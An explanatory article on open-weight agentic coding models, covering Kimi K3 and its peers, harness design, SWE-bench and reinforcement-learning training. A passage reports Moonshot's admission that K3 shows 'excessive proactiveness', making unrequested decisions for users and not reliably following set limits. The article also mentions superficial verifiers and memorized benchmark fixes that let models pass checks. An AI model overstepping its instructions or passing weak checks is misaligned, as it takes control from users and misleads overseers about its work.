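# Open-weight agentic coding models and competitive pressure in AI development

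## What are open-weight models, and who makes them?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls or licenses, and customers pay to send it requests. The strongest language models have been closed for most of the time since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and they still are. But since 2025 several developers, most of them Chinese, have published the weights of agentic coding models, which carry out programming tasks over many steps, running commands and tests as they go. A company that dislikes the price or terms of a closed coding model can now use an open-weight one instead. Whether this pushes prices down, or pushes closed developers to move faster and take less care over safety, depends in part on what a published model contains, what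 it takes to run one, and who publishes them.

### Weights, tokens and experts

A language model is a very large formula for predicting text. Its input is a sequence of tokens (short words, parts of longer words, punctuation marks and so on), and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. This process produces answers, computer code and instructions to other programs. The numbers in the formula are called weights, or parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them over trillions of tokens until the predictions are good. After that, running the model requires only the weights and a fairly short description of how to combine them.

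One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. The context window, the most tokens the model can take into account at once, is 1,048,576 tokens, or nearly 800,000 words by the usual rule of thumb of three English words to four tokens. A coding agent needs a large context window because the files it opens, the output of the commands it runs and the record of its earlier steps all have to fit.

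At two bytes per weight, a common format, 2.8 trillion weights would take up 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot trained K3 to work with less precise numbers of about half a byte each. The programmer Willison (2026) put the published files at 1.56 terabytes, which is still far more than the memory of any ordinary computer.

K3 is also a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the model's weights to process each token. It has 93 layers, and in all but one of them, most of the weights are divided among 896 blocks called "experts". In each of these layers, a small component called the router scores the experts for every token and selects 16. Two additional experts process every token. The layer combines the experts' outputs and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router. Developers don't assign subjects to the experts, so any specialisation develops during training.

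K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, a little under 4%, to process any one token. That share is higher than the fraction of experts used, 16 out of 896 or just under 2%, because some parts of the model, such as the ones that relate tokens to each other, run every time. Developers therefore quote two sizes for such a model. The total number of weights determines how much memory it needs, because the router may select any expert for the next token, so all of them have to be in memory. The number of active weights, those used for a given token, determines most of the arithmetic. At about two operations per active weight, K3 needs roughly 200 billion operations per token, while a model of the same size without experts would need 5.6 trillion.

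K3 is unusually big, but it has a typical share of active weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a model with 975 billion weights, 41 billion of them active, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes one with 816 billion, 42 billion of them active.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A user of a closed model sends text and gets text back. The developer can read or refuse requests, change or retire the model, and set the terms for any customisation.

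A user who has the weights can run the model on any machine that is big enough, for as long as they like, because the developer has no way to recall a copy. They can also modify the model by continuing its training on other data, which is called fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up that sells a fine-tuning platform, published Inkling's weights "so that people can make it their own". Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving harmful help. Researchers can study an open-weight model by recording the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, whereas a closed service normally returns only the finished text.

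The weights alone are not enough to repeat a model's training from the beginning, with or without changes, because that takes the training data and training code. Along with K3's weights, Moonshot released a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, including tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). But it did not release the training datasets and described only how it had collected them, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Outsiders can therefore learn a lot about how Moonshot built K3, but they cannot check, for instance, whether the data contained a benchmark's questions or the outputs of a competitor's model.

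Fully open models close that gap. The best-known American source is Ai2, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Ai2 released *Olmo 3* in November 2025 with what it calls the entire "model flow", and users can trace the model back to its training data. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 30, 2026, presents five small models with their training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion weights, about a thousandth of K3's total. Ai2 made the series to reduce the computing power researchers need to study how language models learn, not to compete with the best closed coding agents.

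"Open weight" has no settled definition. The analyst firm RedMonk sorts models by licence. Its *Open and Closed* (2026) calls a model "fully open" if it has a recognised open-source licence and "open weight" if its licence restricts use in some way. By that definition DeepSeek's models are fully open, although DeepSeek has not published their training data. The research group Epoch AI tracks releases on its page *Open-weight models*, and counts a model as open-weight if its core parameters are public. This test is simpler, and more useful for questions about competition, because public weights let others run the model. It doesn't account for licences, some of which limit commercial use.

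### Three ways to use a model

The most direct way to use a model is through the developer's own service, either an app or an API, an interface through which other programs send requests that are billed by the token. Open-weight models are often released this way first. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), offered the model through the company's apps, coding tool and API, and promised the weights by July 27. Moonshot opened the service for its successor, K3.1 Pro, on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*), so the model was in practice closed for about the first twelve days.

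An inference provider is a company that runs models on its own hardware and sells access to them. It needs an agreement with the developer to sell a closed model, but several providers can sell the same open-weight model if they have the chips and its licence permits the business. Meta named seven outlets for Muse Spark Open on the day of release, including Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI. The big cloud companies also sell access to open-weight models. eWeek's *Amazon Bedrock Adds 18 Open-Weight Models* describes a single update in which Amazon's model-hosting service added models from Mistral, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, MiniMax, Moonshot and Qwen. A customer who uses a provider does not have to own hardware or send code to the model's developer.

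The same weights can still produce different results depending on the software around them. K3 is meant to have its own earlier reasoning passed back to it at every step of a task, and Moonshot warns that its output quality can become "highly unstable" if the software omits that reasoning.

The last option is to run the model on one's own hardware. The user downloads the files, typically from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, and loads them into a free program such as vLLM or SGLang. The obstacle is memory. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators (specialised chips for AI calculations) with fast connections between them. Moonshot says this is for efficiency, so 64 is probably not the minimum, but running K3 at home is still impractical.

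Muse Spark Open, by contrast, is small enough that Meta runs it on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Its mixture-of-experts design makes it fast enough to use this way, because only 42 billion of its 816 billion weights are active for each token. Each machine can read 1.2 terabytes from memory per second. If every weight takes one byte, reading the active weights at that speed takes about 35 milliseconds per token, which is comfortable for a coding agent. Reading all the weights would take about 680 milliseconds, which is very slow. Even so, most programmers don't own two desktop computers with the maximum memory. Nobody needs permission to run the large open-weight models, but in practice users without that sort of hardware depend on a provider, and much of the competition that open weights create is between providers.

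### The developers

China has the largest group of companies that publish strong open-weight models. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) makes GLM, and the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba makes Qwen, while DeepSeek and MiniMax name their models after themselves. All 17 Chinese models in RedMonk's May 2026 survey had downloadable weights, while 64% of the 42 American models were closed. RedMonk chose models with scores on a handful of older benchmarks, so the survey is not a complete count. In the United States, the main publishers of open weights are Meta, Amazon, Thinking Machines Lab and Ai2. The main closed competitors are also American: Anthropic with Claude, OpenAI with GPT and Google with Gemini. Google and OpenAI have each released some open-weight models too, as the Bedrock list shows, and Meta keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, according to Kitson (2026),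 *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to Amazon Ergo

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. An Epoch AI newsletter at the end of that month described R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. R1 showed that an open-weight model could come close to a leading closed one, though it was better at working through hard questions than at using tools over long tasks.

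Kimi K2 followed in July 2025 and was designed for agents. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), lists 1 trillion total weights, 32 billion of them active, and describes a training stage in which the model improved by acting in real and simulated environments. Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July 2026 and published its weights on July 27. K3 has nearly three times as many total weights as K2 and more than three times as many active ones. Thinking Machines Lab had released Inkling, its first open-weight model, on July 15.

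Releases came closer together in the autumn. Meta published Muse Spark Open on October 15, calling it the most capable American open-weight model so far. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training, had its weights released on November 4 (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). On December 1, Amazon released Ergo, a model for software engineering and other agentic work. It has 1.1 trillion weights and is the first open-weight model that Amazon developed itself, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Customers could immediately use it through Bedrock or download it from Hugging Face (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). On December 3, Ergo ranked highest among American open-weight models on the index Raschka used to compare models, and K3.1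 Pro ranked highest among all open-weight models. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above both.

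## How does a coding agent differ from a code-completion model?

A code-completion model predicts a piece of code at one place in a file, and the programmer still has to find the right file, decide what belongs there and test the result. An agentic coding model takes on a whole task, such as fixing a reported bug, and can do most of that work itself. As a result, developers of open-weight and closed coding models now compete mainly on how much of a job their models can finish unaided.

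### Completing code

GitHub Copilot, a completion tool from 2021, ran on a version of Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on Python files from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex by giving it the beginning of a function, a named block of code that does one job. This beginning contained the function's name, its inputs and a short description in English, and Codex continued the text token by token. Codex would go on to write more functions after finishing the first, so the researchers stopped it at the first sign of something new, such as a line starting with "def", the word that opens a function in Python.

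Their test, HumanEval, has 164 of these problems. One is to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The researchers wrote every problem by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published exercises. Each problem has about eight unit tests on average, small programs that check the function's output for given inputs. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion weights, solved 28.8% of the problems on its first attempt, while GPT-3, which had no special training on code, solved none.

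Codex did much better with more attempts. A version with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt each. When the researchers generated 100 attempts per problem and picked the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, the score rose to 44.5%. Picking one that passed the unit tests raised it to 77.5%. The model could often write a correct function, but its probabilities were a poor guide to which attempt was correct. The 77.5% is an upper limit, because the tests that selected the attempt also graded it. An editor could not use this method, because a function that someone is still typing usually has no tests yet, and Copilot's users wanted a single suggestion.

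Codex was also limited to the code before the cursor, although in the middle of a file the code after it often shows what is missing. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, addressed this by rearranging the training data. They split half of their documents at random points into a beginning, a middle and an end, then moved the middle to the back and marked the start of each piece with a special token. A model trained on this text still predicts from left to right, but it processes the beginning and end before it reaches the middle. In an editor, the completion tool sends the model the code above the cursor, the code below it and the marker for the middle. The model then writes until it produces a token that signals the gap is filled.

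The researchers trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion weights, with and without the rearranged documents. The models that learned to fill in the middle were just as good at ordinary prediction as those that didn't. Adding the skill later by fine-tuning took a lot of extra computation. Fill-in-the-middle made completion more useful, but the models still could not open another file or run the code they wrote.

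### The agent's loop

To run code, a model needs a harness, a program that connects it to a computer. The model still produces only text, but some of that text is now a tool call, a request in an agreed format to run a particular command. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how this works in OpenAI's coding agent, which reuses the name Codex. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which produces the next tool call. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool call, such as a report that the work is done or a question.

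*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a small agent for teaching and research whose loop takes up only 18 lines of Python. Ark has five tools, which let the model list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, and finish by submitting a patch (a list of lines to add and remove). Valente tried it on ten small tasks in the code of an imaginary online shop. In one, Ark used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to fix a bug in the function that splits the product catalogue into pages, which took 18 seconds and six tool calls.

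The table below traces an invented, slightly harder version of that bug. Each page should show ten products. Page numbers start at 1 for customers but at 0 in the code.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | With a completion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the task | "Page 1 of the catalogue starts at product 11" | Programmer reads it |
| 2 | Lists the files | Eight source files and a folder of tests | Programmer looks around |
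| 3 | Searches for "page" | A function in `products.py`, and a call to it in `reports.py` | Programmer searches |
| 4 | Opens `products.py` | A page runs from `page * 10` to `(page + 1) * 10` | Programmer opens the file |
| 5 | Runs the tests | One fails: expected product 1, got product 11 | Programmer runs them |
| 6 | Plans a fix and changes the start to `(page - 1) * 10` | Edit saved | Model can suggest the line, then hands back |
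| 7 | Runs the tests again | The test still fails: expected 10 products, got 20 | Programmer runs them |
| 8 | Reads the error and changes the end to `page * 10` | Edit saved | Model can suggest the line, then hands back |
| 9 | Opens `reports.py`, which asks for page 0, and changes that to page 1 | Edit saved | Programmer finds the call; model can suggest the change |
| 10 | Runs all the tests and stops | All pass; the agent summarises its changes | Programmer runs them and decides whether the work is done |

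A completion model can help with steps 6, 8 and 9, but only after the programmer has found the place to edit and put the cursor there. The first fix is wrong, which a completion tool would not reveal. The agent detects the error when the test fails at step 7, and the error message (20 products instead of 10) points to the line the agent missed.

Step 9 is easy to leave out. The sales report requests page 0 because its author had worked around the old numbering, and after the fix that request would return an empty list. If no test covers the report, an agent that stops after step 8 will see every test pass. Ark failed similarly when Valente asked it to rename a search function. It changed the function and the visible test but left another module using the old name. In its other failure, it made the shop reject invalid orders but overlooked customer records without an ID. The tests that Ark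 could run passed both times, but hidden tests exposed the mistakes. Ark solved the other eight tasks, though Valente ran each task only once and the results could vary between runs.

### What the harness does

AI Engineer's *Codex, Behind the Harness* (2026), a write-up of a conference talk, lists the jobs of a harness as assembling context, exposing tools, managing execution and carrying state between interactions. Before the model sees the user's request, for example, the Codex harness assembles general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the rules on which folders the agent may change, and the current folder. Many harnesses also include a file called AGENTS.md, where a team can record its coding conventions and its build and test commands.

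To carry state, the harness resends the whole conversation at every step, because a language model retains nothing from one request to the next. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation is 200,000 tokens long by step 100, and the harness has sent about 10 million tokens in total. Providers reduce the computation by storing the calculations for text they have already processed, but this only helps if the new request starts with exactly the same text as the old one. According to Bolin, switching models or changing the list of tools mid-session loses the stored calculations. The Codex team once caused this by accident, when a bug listed the tools in an inconsistent order.

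Long tasks can also fill the context window. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a much shorter version that keeps the important points, a step called compaction. OpenCode, a popular open-source harness, also has a model write a summary. Ark instead sends only the four most recent steps and a list of what it has already read and searched.

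The harness also limits what the agent can do to the computer. Ark works on a copy of the project, can run only one fixed test command, and asks the user before it applies a patch. Codex runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) in a sandbox, which restricts their access to files and the network. The sandbox doesn't cover tools that users connect from other sources, so those tools need their own protections.

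### What the model has to learn

A model that writes good code may still work poorly as an agent, even with a good harness. Valente first tried Ark with two open-weight Qwen coding models, with 14 billion and 30 billion weights. They often got the tool-call format wrong or produced patches that didn't work, and Valente switched to the closed GPT-5.4 mini. This result shows that writing code and operating tools are separate skills. It doesn't show that open-weight models in general are bad agents, because these two are much smaller than Kimi K3. A harness can fix some mistakes, but it can't choose the next command for the model. Ark gives the model one retry when a reply has the wrong format, and it corrects patches that state the wrong number of lines.

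The model also has to respond to errors. It must trace an error message to the right line of code and give up on a plan that isn't working. Developers train this with long practice tasks in which the model runs real commands. Moonshot AI trained K3 by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, on tasks up to a million tokens long. The tasks ran in sandboxes that kept their state as the work went on.

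Compaction also requires the model to continue from a summary that omits details of its earlier work. K3 seems to do this well. Moonshot AI reports that on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K3 scored 91.2 when the harness shortened the conversation at 300,000 tokens and 90.4 when it kept everything. Summarizing may lose less in a web search than in a programming task, where exact names and line numbers matter more.

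Some models can also divide up the work. The main agent writes instructions for several subagents and receives only their results. Each subagent has its own context window. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on one of K3's predecessors, describes such a system, Agent Swarm, which finished tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The speedup depends on whether parts of the task can run at the same time. Three people could search three folders at once, but in the catalogue example nobody could have done step 8 before seeing the result of step 7.

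### SWE-bench

HumanEval could not measure most of these skills, because its problems fit in a few lines and involve no searching. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from real maintenance work. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without the rest of each change, and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

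For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the project as it was before the fix. On average, the issue has 195 words and the project has 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files. The original fixes changed an average of 33 lines. The model does not see the tests used to check its patch. To solve a task, the patch has to make the failing tests pass without breaking the tests that passed before, typically about 50.

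The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It was not working as an agent, but wrote each patch in one go from files that a simple search program had picked because they shared words with the issue. With room for 27,000 tokens of code, the program found none of the files that needed changing in almost half of the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, it still solved only 4.8%, and cutting those files down to the lines around the fix raised this to 5.9%. So finding the right place was only part of the problem. Their experiment cannot separate the other two likely causes, that the models of 2023 were weak and that they could not run their code and try again.

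SWE-agent, released in 2024, was one of the first systems to show that a model in a loop could fix issues like these by itself. Scores then rose quickly. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked for unfair tests and vague descriptions. By February 2026, when OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, the best score on that set had reached 80.9%.

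OpenAI had re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks, all ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the full set. In one, the tests require a function name that is not given in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. If no model could pass the flawed tasks fairly, the highest score a model could fairly get would be about 84%, not far above what the best models already scored. But models could pass some of them by having memorized the fixes. The projects are public, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recite details of the original fixes. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the test. Memorization and the easier set of tasks probably don't explain all of the rise from 2% to 80%, but SWE-bench Verified can no longer separate the best models, so developers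 now compare them on newer tests with longer tasks.

### Kimi K3's long runs

For K3's launch, Moonshot AI gave the model much bigger jobs than a SWE-bench fix. In one, K3 and several closed models had up to 24 hours each to speed up four GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on AI chips. Each model worked alone in an identical sandbox, where it could measure a kernel, rewrite it and measure again. Moonshot reports that K3 came close to Claude Fable 5 and did much better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It adds that an early version of K3 did most of the team's own kernel work late in the model's development.

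In another run, K3 spent 48 hours designing a chip to run a very small language model, using open-source design software and no human help. The design fits in 4 square millimetres and has about 1.5 million standard cells, the basic building blocks of a digital chip. In simulation it produces over 8,700 tokens per second. Moonshot calls this an early proof of concept. K3 also wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and reproduced a set of astrophysics results in about two hours. Moonshot estimates that the astrophysics work would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. For that work, K3 read more than 20 papers and found inconsistencies in published formulas.

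Moonshot ran these demonstrations itself, chose the tasks, and does not say how often K3 failed at similar ones. The kernel test is the most informative, because several models did the same work and speed is easy to measure, but even there Moonshot was testing K3 on the type of work its own engineers do every day. Still, the runs show that an open-weight model can, at least sometimes, keep a large project going for a day or two and produce something that works.

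### Too much initiative, and broken sessions

Moonshot AI also lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's weaknesses. Because its training emphasized long, difficult tasks, K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it runs into a minor problem or an ambiguous request. In the catalogue example, it might redesign the sales report while it had the file open. Completion models don't pose this problem, because their suggestions do nothing until the programmer accepts them. Moonshot advises users to set explicit limits in the general instructions or in AGENTS.md. The model may not follow these instructions, whereas a sandbox enforces its limits either way.

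Another weakness of K3 is that its output can become unstable if it takes over a session that another model started, because it depends on its own earlier reasoning. Moonshot recommends against switching to K3 partway through a session. A harness could not easily fix this by passing along the other model's reasoning. Codex, for instance, receives part of the reasoning of OpenAI's models in encrypted form, and Bolin explains that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt it. Someone who runs out of credit with a closed model halfway through a task may therefore have to start a new session with K3, though the first agent's changes to files will remain.

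Moonshot concedes that K3 is noticeably less pleasant to use than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. K3.1 Pro has since replaced K3 as Moonshot's best model.

### Where the distinction blurs

The same model can do both jobs. Bavarian and colleagues showed that training a model to fill in the middle of a text doesn't make it worse at ordinary left-to-right prediction, and an agentic model can also complete a line of code if a program asks it to. A very large model is a poor choice for this, though, because programmers want suggestions almost instantly as they type. "Completion model" and "agentic model" therefore describe what a developer trained a model to do well, and don't rule out other uses.

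Some systems fall in between. Agentless, a research system, has a model find the relevant code, write a patch and check it in a fixed order, so the model never chooses the next step. Valente notes that Agentless got competitive results on benchmarks, which suggests that a fixed procedure is enough for many bug fixes. It helps less with open-ended tasks such as chip design, and most coding tools now let the model decide the next step.

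It is harder to say how much of an agent's performance comes from its harness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggests that a lot of it does. It found that GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on its set of tests but was not better to use, and it attributes this partly to OpenAI's cruder harness at the time.

K3's test scores, however, hardly change with the harness. On DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, it scored 67.5 with Moonshot's Kimi Code and 67.3 with mini-SWE-agent, which has only about 100 lines of code. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, it scored 72.9 with Kimi Code and 73.7 with Anthropic's Claude Code. Differences this small could easily be chance. Both findings can be true if a basic harness is enough for a model to solve a well-defined task, while a better one helps with things these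 tests don't measure, such as asking for permission at sensible moments or keeping the user informed.

If so, customers can change models and keep a harness they like. Codex's harness is open source and can send requests to any service that supports the same interface. Moonshot's service accepts requests in formats compatible with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and Moonshot ran K3 inside Claude Code for several of its published tests.

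## How are open-weight coding agents trained?

Training a coding agent takes four main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict ordinary text and code. In mid-training, it trains further on whole software projects and records of agents at work. In supervised training, it learns to imitate good examples of finished tasks. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it practises on tasks that a program can check. Most of the skills that separate an agent from a completion model, such as calling tools in the right format and recovering from a failed test, come from the last three stages.

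One of the better-documented examples is Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 80 billion weights, 3 billion of them active. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes its training. Qwen3-Coder-Next is small next to Kimi K3, but larger models go through much the same stages. *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi, October 2026) describes the phone maker's much bigger training run for two models with 310 billion and 1.02 trillion weights.

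### Pretraining and mid-training

Pretraining text comes from web pages, books, papers and code. Xiaomi used 30 trillion tokens for its larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and 48 trillion for the smaller one, MiMo-V2.6-Flash. The Qwen Team skipped this stage by starting from Qwen3-Next, a general model that Alibaba had already trained.

Mid-training is the same prediction exercise on more carefully chosen text. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, it covered "trillions of tokens" and 370 programming languages, up from 92 for an earlier Qwen coding model. About 600 billion of those tokens were repository-level code, which joins a project's files into a single long text. A function's definition may be in a different file thousands of tokens before a call to it, so the model learns to use information from other files when predicting the call. To fit such texts, the team extended the context window from 32,768 to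 262,144 tokens. The team found repository-level data more useful than single files.

The team also turned GitHub pull requests into exercises. Each one contains a description of a problem, the code before the change, other project files that may or may not be relevant, and the programmers' edit. To predict the edit well, a model first has to find the right place in the code. The rest of the training data includes fill-in-the-middle examples, so the model can also serve as a completion tool, and web pages that an older Qwen model had stripped of advertisements and stray formatting. In a test, this clean-up raised the score on EvalPlus, a set of short programming problems, from 54.4 to 63.1. Developers also decide what to leave out at this stage, such as material on hacking.

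Finally, the mixture contains recordings of a larger Qwen model attempting practice tasks in six harnesses. The team removed runs that failed, stopped early or contained malformed tool calls. It added as little of this synthetic data as it could, because too much makes a model's answers less varied and the model harder to adapt later.

### Learning from recorded runs

A recorded run of a model in its harness contains the task, the model's reasoning, each tool call and each result. In supervised training, the new model learns to predict what the recorded model wrote at each point. This is distillation if the recordings come from another model, which may be one of the developer's own or a competitor's closed model.

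The Qwen Team trained on verified runs, company data, and questions and answers based on software documentation. To check the material, an agent acted as a user and tried the code or commands in each answer. The team dropped answers that didn't work or didn't help. For questions of style, another model compared pairs of answers and ranked them.

Most training recipes discard failed runs, but this wastes a lot of good work, since an agent may find the right file and understand the bug but get the last edit wrong. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) collected 107,000 runs from two large open-weight models and estimated at each point how likely the run was to succeed. It then also trained on the parts of failed runs where that estimate rose.

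However, a model trained to imitate another rarely becomes much better than the model it copies, and a developer at the frontier may have no better model to copy. Developers can improve a model further with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts.

### Tasks that can check themselves

Training a coding agent with reinforcement learning requires many tasks that can be checked automatically. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list three parts of such a task: a description of the problem, a project set up so that its code runs, and a verifier, usually a set of tests. Every attempt starts in a fresh sandbox with the right versions of the other software the project needs. If the sandbox crashes, Du and colleagues leave the attempt out of training, because otherwise the model would be penalized for a failure it didn't cause.

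The Qwen Team made its tasks in two ways. The first starts from real pull requests, much as SWE-bench does. The team split each pull request into the buggy code, the fix and the tests, then had an agent build a working environment and write a script to check the result. The team accepted a task only if the script distinguished the buggy version from the fixed one by running them. This produced 807,693 tasks from 52,960 projects.

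The second way is to add bugs to working projects. A model or a simple rule changes some code, and the team keeps the bug only if existing tests then fail and undoing the change makes them pass again. A model writes the bug report. About 5,000 projects yielded 851,898 tasks this way, an average of about 170 each. These tasks are cheaper to produce, but artificial bugs may differ from the mistakes programmers make.

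The verifiers that test an agent's code also have to be checked. Some of the agents that built environments wrote verifiers that looked at something superficial instead of testing the code, so the team trained a dedicated model to build environments and added a detector for verifiers that didn't work. Another agent removed tasks that were vague and tests that didn't match the task description.

Xiaomi went further and had an agent attempt each coding task four times. A second agent read the task, the tests and all four attempts, and judged for itself which solutions were right. If a wrong solution passed, the tests were probably too weak, and if a correct one failed, they were probably too strict. For tasks with a known fix, Xiaomi also ran the tests eight times to find any that passed or failed at random. These precautions address the kind of flaw that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.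 Such flaws distort benchmark scores, and in training they also teach the model the wrong thing.

The sandboxes are fairly cheap. Peng and colleagues estimate that running 128 of them for ten days would cost $7,078 from two commercial services, or $3,362 with their own free software on rented machines. The second figure falls to $673 on spare cloud capacity that the provider can take back at short notice. The AI chips that run and update the model cost more.

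### Group-relative policy optimisation

The model now attempts a task, the verifier gives it a reward (say 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure), and training adjusts the weights. A bare reward isn't very informative, because a pass means little on an easy task and a lot on a hard one. Group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems, handles this by comparing several attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an advantage:

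advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. A pass scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and a failure scores (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes every token the model wrote in the two passing attempts a little more likely in the same context, and every token it wrote in the six failing attempts a little less likely. It ignores tool output because the model didn't write it, and it limits how far one update can change the probabilities.

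The size of the advantage depends on how unusual the result is:

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts at a task get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens often on hard tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that 43% of groups of eight provide no learning signal when each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, and 66% when the chance is 5%. Developers therefore choose tasks that the model solves some of the time. The Qwen Team estimated each task's pass rate beforehand and removed tasks that were too easy, along with failures that were only noise.

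Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI instead gave partial credit. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 new requirements gets a reward of 0.25. But if it breaks anything that worked before, it gets 0, so the model can't trade old features for new ones. They had reason to expect partial credit to help, because half of the failed attempts they examined on one benchmark passed at least 86% of the tests for the new feature.

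Surge AI trained Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 Code on a single pass through 1,700 tasks, using 64 Nvidia H200 chips. The model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. Surge AI sells training tasks, so it has an interest in showing that they work, but it did check that none of the tasks overlapped with the benchmarks. Because the weights were published, Surge AI could improve a trillion-parameter model that it had not built.

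Xiaomi used GRPO on a far larger scale. Each update of MiMo-V2.6 used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts each, for a total of about 25,000 attempts and roughly 3 billion tokens. This stage cost $2.6 million for the Pro model and $0.9 million for Flash. Pro's score on DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and Flash's rose from 48.7 to 65.7.

### Credit assignment in long tasks

GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. In the earlier example of the shop's catalogue pages, the agent's first fix was wrong and its second was right. If that attempt passed and scored +1.73, training would encourage the wrong fix just as strongly as the right one. If a careless last edit made an otherwise good attempt fail, training would discourage the good steps too. Over many attempts these errors partly cancel out, since useful steps turn up more often in successes, but a single reward at the end of a hundred-step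 attempt gives very little information about each step. Working out which steps deserve the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a smaller reward for progress along the way, based on finding relevant files and fixing failing tests. A relevant file counts 0.2 once its name appears in the agent's search results and 1 once the agent has read it, and reading it again adds nothing. The test measure is how many of the failing tests now pass, minus a penalty if any test that used to pass has broken. A copy of the sandbox repeats each edit and runs the tests in the background, so the delay averaged only about two seconds per attempt.

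Each step gets credit for the change it causes. With the weights that Cui and colleagues chose, a step that fixes the only failing test in the catalogue example would receive 0.2, and the step just before it would receive a further 0.036 for helping to prepare the fix. An edit that broke one of 50 working tests would lose 0.022. An agent cannot increase its reward by breaking a test and then repairing it, because the loss and the gain cancel. These amounts are small compared with the reward for the whole attempt, which still has the most influence on training.

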